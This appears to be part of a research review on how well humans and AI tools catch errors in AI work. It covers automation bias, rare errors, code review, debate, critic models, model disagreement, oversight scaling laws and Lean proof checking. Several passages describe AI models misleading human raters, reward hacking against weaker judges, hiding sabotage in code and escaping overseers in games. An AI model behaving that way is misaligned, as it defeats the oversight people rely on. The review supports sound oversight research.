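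Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar weakness in a larger group of 86 Python programmers. They asked the programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Adding explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

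### Clearer displays and extra suggestions

Reviewers might catch more errors if the software made its work easier to inspect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this with an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

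The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format came with different questions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as misreading a price.

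The researchers then combined the list with the full record and gave it to 12 new participants, who each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The average time participants took to reject a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

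The new display may have caused some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the agent had not met it. A letter that listed a claimant's ten conditions with a tick or cross beside each could reassure the benefits officer in the same way.

Reviewers could also be shown more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared judgements from more than 420 members of the public with answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from facts and long documents to detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 69% of the time and the majority human answer was right 50% of the time. The humans were right and the model wrong on only about 9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained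 about nine points over the model alone. Choosing by the model's and the humans' stated confidence gained 0.4 points.

For the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. But accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

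The comparison covered only 122 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit on the wrong answers. Experts might also have done better than the public on the graduate-level science. Still, someone whose job is to approve AI work adds little by agreeing with it when it is right. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so an office could not have used it to decide which answers needed human review.

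### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and its best-known demonstration with AI is a 2023 experiment on breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

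When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

These figures probably overstate how much harm the suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not compare the results with readings done without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says that the AI system was simulated and that its error rate is one reason not to apply the figures directly to practice.

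A study published in July 2026 avoided two of these weaknesses by using a commercial AI tool and having the same people read without it first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases, and again six weeks later with a tool that marked suspicious areas. Among the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

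Wrong marks on healthy breasts did not mislead the readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, up from 21% without it. The readers may just have become more reluctant to call anybody back in the second round, which would have made them catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy cases. But if the tool caused the difference, people are better at dismissing a false alarm than at noticing something the tool did not mark.

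False alarms can still mislead inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, versus 63% when they read the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

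These results suggest a problem with having a second AI model flag doubtful letters for the benefits officer. She might handle the flagged letters well, dismissing needless warnings, but she might read the rest even less closely because they weren't flagged.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, found that despite automation bias, humans working with AI did better on average than humans alone. They did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

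At the benefits office the AI is right 99 times in 100, so an officer who freely overruled it could easily make things worse. If she caught two of the day's five wrong letters but also mistook 5% of the correct ones for errors, she would reject about 25 correct letters. Those mistakes would do little harm if someone then examined the rejected letters properly, but a good deal of harm if her rejection were final.

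### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

People are worse at finding things they seldom encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The benefits system's error rate is also one in a hundred.

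*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. They also raised fewer false alarms than when cancerous cells were common. This suggests that they wanted stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous, and had not simply stopped paying attention.

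Adding reviewers may not solve this, because they all develop the same bias. If each of three independent reviewers has a probability p of recognising a cancerous cell, the probability that at least two of them do is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority of three is more likely to be right than one person only when each person is right more than half the time. At the students' rate of 48.9%, a majority of three would do slightly worse, at 48.4%. In the data, too, majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones. An agency that had three officers approve every letter by majority vote could triple the cost of approval without catching more mistakes.

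These experiments used pictures rather than benefit decisions, and an officer cannot spot a wrong letter at a glance. But the same cause probably applies, since someone who has just approved 99 correct letters has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Naito also notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare.

A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, but fewer errors may still get through. Suppose the officer's miss rates matched those in Wolfe's experiment. If 10% of her 500 letters were wrong, she would miss 16% of the 50 errors, or eight. If 1% were wrong, she would miss 30% of the five errors, or between one and two, so claimants would be better off. But if the agency responded by sending out six times as many letters, about nine errors would get through, more than before the system improved, even if she had just as long to read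 each letter.

The officer is also less to blame for missing a rare error than a common one. A manager can't reasonably treat a miss as proof of carelessness when attentive people missed 30% of rare targets in an experiment. But the manager can plant errors to measure how often the officer misses them.

Sorting the letters by risk would change what an officer expects to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that if AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists could subconsciously change how readily they report a cancer when a list contains a larger share of them. By the same reasoning, the officer might become more alert when reading the doubtful letters and less alert when reading the rest, where errors would be rarer than in the unsorted letters.

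### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Experiments last an hour or two, so they reveal little about people who review AI work every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 196,212 code changes that 802 developers proposed between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose managers ordered programmers to double their output. Over that time, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

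The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, despite having twice as many reviews to do. Reviewers probably gave each change less attention than before, but the figures don't prove that they stopped checking, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

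The share of changes that programmers later reversed still did not rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since programmers would have had to undo a lot of broken code. The researchers also found that in the two weeks after each AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They call this suggestive because they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for the same code.

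The reversal rate is weaker evidence about whether the reviews worked. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the probability that each is wrong and d is the probability that somebody detects the error. The organisation sees only the detected errors, V × p × d. If 4% of 1,000 code changes are faulty and people later notice half of the faults, they reverse 20 changes and leave 20 faults in place. If 8% are faulty and people notice only a quarter, they still reverse 20 changes but leave 60 faults. Nothing in the study indicates that the second case happened, but the reversal rate would be the same if it had.

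There are also less worrying explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer did, or the human reviews may never have caught many faults. The reversal rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and it wouldn't reveal undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. A benefits office that judged its officer by how many decisions it later reversed would have the same problem, because the count would leave out claimants who never appeal.

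Reviewers on open-source AI projects are also leaving fewer comments per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, among changes without detectable AI use, the share getting a formal human review stayed at about 80%. But comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from their early-2024 level, including on those changes. An organisation that records only whether a review took place would miss this decline.

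In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe how AI has changed their work as reviewers. The extra volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, according to the paper. Fatigue is a plausible reason for silent approvals, but neither study of code changes measured it or can separate it from a lack of time. One company, StrongDM, has stopped asking people to review code, and its instructions to AI agents forbid human review.

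### Conditions under which reviewers do better

One fairly simple remedy is for reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including having them decide before they saw its suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people liked the methods less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

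Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants chose better checks and interpreted the results better, though they did not make more checks. Their confidence remained about as high as before. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

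A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had failed its test. They fixed one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference could be much smaller. But the benefits officer typically approves about a hundred correct letters between wrong ones, and she gets no signal when she has missed one.

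Her manager could supply that feedback by planting known errors, and could make them more common than real ones. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in test images with known answers and told people whether they had labeled those correctly. When a fifth of the test images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When half of the test images did, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

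The researchers also asked some participants to estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then used the test images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. Where a fifth of the test images were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells. When the researchers combined a group's corrected estimates instead, the group missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. A benefits agency could likewise ask officers how likely each letter is to be wrong, instead of giving them only an approve button.

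Most of these remedies take time. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured diligence by keystrokes could therefore reward people who miss mistakes over people who catch them.

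An officer who worked out each award herself before seeing the system's decision could check only 48 letters a day. That is too few to protect every claimant, but she could check a random sample. After 20 working days she would have checked 960 letters and, if she made no mistakes herself, found about ten wrong ones. The agency could then estimate the system's error rate without relying on how carefully anyone had read the other 9,040 letters.

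## How well AI-assisted checking works in experiments

Reviewers who miss half the errors in AI work might catch more if a second AI system pointed out mistakes or argued with the first one. To test this, researchers put a judge in the reviewer's role and pick questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They compare the judge's accuracy with a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy when answering alone or listening to one AI adviser. The results depend heavily on the baseline and on whether the AI systems have information that the judge lacks.

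### Early experiments

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often answered them wrongly. People who used the chatbot did better than both people working alone and the chatbot alone. The experiment did not show what would happen if a system argued for wrong answers.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while two AI models that had the text argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so debate may have helped partly by showing them evidence from the text. That would still be useful to the benefits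 officer, who can't read a whole file in 58 seconds.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The same year, OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false problems than the model did alone.

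### Debate with human judges

The newest study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues. They ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no documents that the judges lacked.

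Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for one answer and took questions, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, which makes its gain less impressive. With only around 90 judges in the group, its final score isn't clearly better than guessing.

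Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than among the programmers who missed hidden mistakes. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having specialists verify them, and the questions required knowledge more than long chains of reasoning.

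An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a higher final accuracy. Debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. An officer advised only by the system that drafted the letter may therefore judge it less accurately than one with no adviser.

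### Showing people what an AI checker found

Most offices would more likely show reviewers a list of possible errors than stage a debate. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a company whose staff reviewed AI-generated video adverts. When reviewers could see an AI checker's findings, a majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, whereas reviewers who couldn't see them marked it wrong in 26% on average. The typical review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

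The comparison suggests that a checker can change human judgements a great deal, which helps only if the checker is accurate. It doesn't establish that the extra marks were right, because it compares a majority with an average, and reviewers could turn the AI's finding into a mark by clicking a thumbs up.

Experts may gain less from AI-assisted checking. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert programmers found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviews also didn't save the programmers time or make them more confident.

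### Critics and weaker AI judges

Much recent research replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper and allows thousands of trials. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming and logic problems and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with its answer. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was the same setup without the critic.

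The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge did less checking of its own. In one of these two pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers examined when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

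Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an employer could test both conditions before buying such a tool: whether the critic is better than the officer at recognising wrong letters, and whether she still opens the file after reading the critique. The employer probably needn't pay for a long debate, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest AI judges' performance by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered the performance of stronger ones.

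Debate might also help during training, before an officer sees any output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied the same problem with an AI judge. They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

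The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing more. They did not test whether people would also stay reliable.

### AI reviewers of code, reports and data

Programming offers the most evidence about AI reviewers, because later bug reports and tests reveal many mistakes. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. The best AI reviewer mentioned the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. A model from the same family had scored 47.7% five months earlier.

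Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from a large company, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test contained only bugs that people had eventually found, so it can't measure how well AI reviewers find bugs that everybody missed. It also didn't count false alarms.

False alarms were a serious problem in the experiments reported in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), by Guo, Gu and colleagues. They asked relatively weak AI models to accept or reject code patches written by a stronger one. In one case, the stronger model had to make a program reject anything other than true or false. Its patch looked right and came with a test, but the programming language treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the program still accepted 1.

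When the reviewers saw the results of the project's official tests, two of the six classified all 122 patches correctly. Those results nearly revealed the answers, because the same tests defined which patches were correct. When the review system used only checks that a program could generate for itself, it rejected 76% of the faulty patches in one set and 80% in another, but it also rejected about two-thirds of the good ones.

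Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model audits the work of another's, and measured how often it caught faulty programs and how often it wrongly flagged correct ones. On ordinary code that had already passed its visible tests, a single reading caught 10.7% of faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% and wrongly flagged 16.0% of correct programs. On scientific code, eight readings initially caught 87.7% of faulty programs and wrongly flagged 68.7% of correct ones. After Dong reworded the task to focus on one step of the calculation, those figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

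The best results came from combining the AI auditor with simple rules. For scientific reports, a program checked whether each number matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way everywhere. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. On 140 datasets with planted faults, rules based on the data's documentation caught 92 and the auditor caught 65. Together they caught 112, and the auditor flagged only 2.9% of the clean data. In a benefits office, a rule could catch every letter that misquotes a payslip but could not detect an error in the payslip itself.

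### Disagreement between models

A cheaper method needs no critique at all. In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. For an answer of T words or word fragments, the score is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability the second model gives to each piece. If it gives a one-word answer a probability of 80%, the score is 1.25. If it gives the answer 2%, the score is 50, and somebody should probably check it.

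On multiple-choice exam questions, the method gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer gave only 59%. One pair of similarly sized models reached 90%. These two models were less similar in ability, with one answering 56% of the questions correctly and the other 72%, but across all pairs the method's success on these questions did not depend on the difference in ability.

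Using disagreement between two models to find errors worked less well on other tasks. Another pair of models of similar size reached only 70% on mathematical word problems. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes a better guide than disagreement. All the models were small by current standards. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both models make.

### How oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows

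As AI systems improve, the tools and people checking them may fall behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how much this matters. They had AI models play games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat it. Then they gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

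1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so the researchers also related them to general ability. They assumed that small improvements don't help a model too weak to understand the game, that its rating then rises in a straight line as ability increases, and that it eventually levels off. Whether oversight becomes easier or harder depends on how steeply the overseer's rating rises compared with that of the model it oversees. In a game about hiding sabotage in computer code, greater ability helped the saboteur much more than the overseer, mainly because more capable saboteurs more often wrote sabotage that worked. In debate, greater ability helped the judge but hardly affected the debaters' ratings.

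Engels and colleagues then estimated the overseer's chance of success when its opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Task | Overseer's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

The debate figure is by far the highest, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. If one large step has a 30% chance of success and two smaller steps each have a 60% chance, the two-step chain does better, succeeding 36% of the time. But a longer chain isn't always better, because every step has to work.

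None of the overseers was human, and the researchers instructed the overseers' opponents to deceive. A system that makes mistakes about self-employment income without trying to deceive should be easier to oversee, so the estimates are more relevant to an officer whose system might be deceptive.

### Work where nobody knows the answer

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise score them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains why good scores may not carry over to other work. Researchers could confirm that they do only by measuring performance on questions nobody can answer. Most of the test questions are also factual, unlike fuzzy tasks such as judging how much an experiment proves, where experts can all be wrong. For example, a panel of nineteenth-century physicists would probably have rejected the correct claim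 that light needs no medium to travel through.

Researchers can get closer by testing non-specialists on questions that specialists can settle, or by using completed research too recent for the model to have learned. Both methods are worthwhile, but they still require somebody who can settle the question, as somebody can for most benefit decisions.

Companies that build the most advanced models have published little about using these methods in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim fits the evidence on debate, since Kenton and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind was an experiment. It is more doubtful for critiques, because OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to integrate AI critics into the work of the people who rate its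 models' answers. Laboratories may also use methods they haven't described.

### What an officer could catch with these tools

The benefits officer can properly check 48 letters a day, so a tool helps her only if wrong letters make up a reasonable share of those it flags. The table shows the results of applying the experimental rates to her 500 letters, five of which are wrong. The assumptions are that she recognises every error in the letters she checks, and that she picks 48 at random if a tool flags more than that.

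| Work in the experiment | Wrong letters flagged (of 5) | Correct letters flagged (of 495) | Wrong letters found in 48 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, random sample | None | None | 0.5 |
| Data, with rules and an AI auditor (Dong) | 4.0 | 14 | 4.0 |
| Exam questions, with model disagreement (Gorbett and Jana) | 1.7 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Scientific code (Dong) | 3.6 | 178 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary code (Dong) | 1.5 | 79 | 0.9 |
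| Code patches without official tests (Guo and colleagues) | 3.8 | 327 | 0.6 |

The figures for exam questions are also based on the assumptions that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and that the office flags the 10% of correct letters with the highest scores.

Checking records against documented rules is the most promising use. The officer could examine all 18 flagged letters in about three hours. She would also be less likely to overlook errors, because more than one in five of these letters would be wrong, instead of one in a hundred. But the faults in that experiment were planted, and real ones may be harder to find. The system for reviewing patches is the least promising. It caught almost as large a share of the errors, but using it would leave her little better off than picking letters at random.

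Debate would be a poor way to screen all 500 letters. Even if she judged correctly 70% of the time, as people did on the COVID-19 claims, she would wrongly reject about 150 correct letters. Debate makes more sense for a few disputed letters where she can look up the deciding fact, such as a transfer on a bank statement. For a question like whether two claimants live together as a couple, none of these experiments includes a detection rate she could rely on.

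## Who can answer for research written by AI

The AI checkers in these experiments miss errors and raise false alarms. Mathematicians have a far more reliable tool that can confirm a proof nobody has read. With it, a person can know that a result is right without being able to explain it, though the two usually go together. Journals, conferences and AI companies now have to decide which of the two they expect from the people named on the work.

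### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program at its core rejects the proof unless each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if the proof is long.

Experts have no such protection when they read a proof in ordinary language. An AI system has now proved a conjecture about quantum computing that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls that he blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

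But Lean checks a proof only against the statement that somebody typed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way of typing the theorem into Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If somebody limited the theorem to exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat could have written.

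Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library written by AI. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

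Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One of these papers concerns a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result.

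To answer for the correctness of such a proof, a person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one and run the code. They should also look for extra axioms, since Lean lets authors assume statements without proving them. Running the code can be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof, which is a reason to run important proofs through a second, independently written checker. These checks are still much less work than following 13 million lines of argument.

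### Proofs that experts trust before they understand them

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both calculations use every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

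A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion of these products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant k, the additions and multiplications needed for a large n-by-n grid number at least

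2^(k(log n)^(4/3)).

This eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally require. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the company's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, but the paper lists Claude as its only author. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that three days after the release, no mathematician had gone through the whole proof.

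Experts could therefore be sure of the result before they could explain it. Aaronson described the bounds precisely but prefaced his account of the method with "From what little I understand so far". He could not yet explain how the proofs get around one well-known obstacle. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow outlined the argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The argument splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, a technique more than a century old. But Fortnow couldn't say what the proof means for a long-running effort to reach the same result through algebraic geometry.

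An engineer who relies on the theorem needs to know only that it is true, but someone applying its ideas to P versus NP, or a teacher whose students ask about it, needs to know why. Similarly, even a perfect checker would not give the benefits officer any reasons to present to a tribunal.

The Lean code contains every step of the reasoning but hardly explains it. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, complained that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", as Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

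This may be temporary. Gasarch predicts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that people will eventually understand these proofs and write readable versions. Some already do. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. They acknowledged that AI had generated the main ideas, but they checked the proof carefully and simplified it, so they can answer for the paper much as if they had thought of it themselves.

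### Authors who have to explain their papers

Academic publishers have decided that an AI system can't be an author. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, stated that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same position. The medical editors also require each author to agree to be accountable for all of the work, which means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about any part of it. An author can accept that duty without personally checking every part.

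These rules guarantee that a paper has a human name on it, but not that the person understands the paper. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying to test authors' understanding for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

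STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and holds them fully responsible for the contents. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and the submissions are public. Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP would be ineligible with Claude as its only author, even though its main result is almost certainly more important than most of what the conference will accept.

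Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. The authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference could turn away a correct and important theorem because nobody could explain it well. This makes sense for a meeting where people come to learn from each other, but the quality of a talk would be a poor test of whether a theorem is true.

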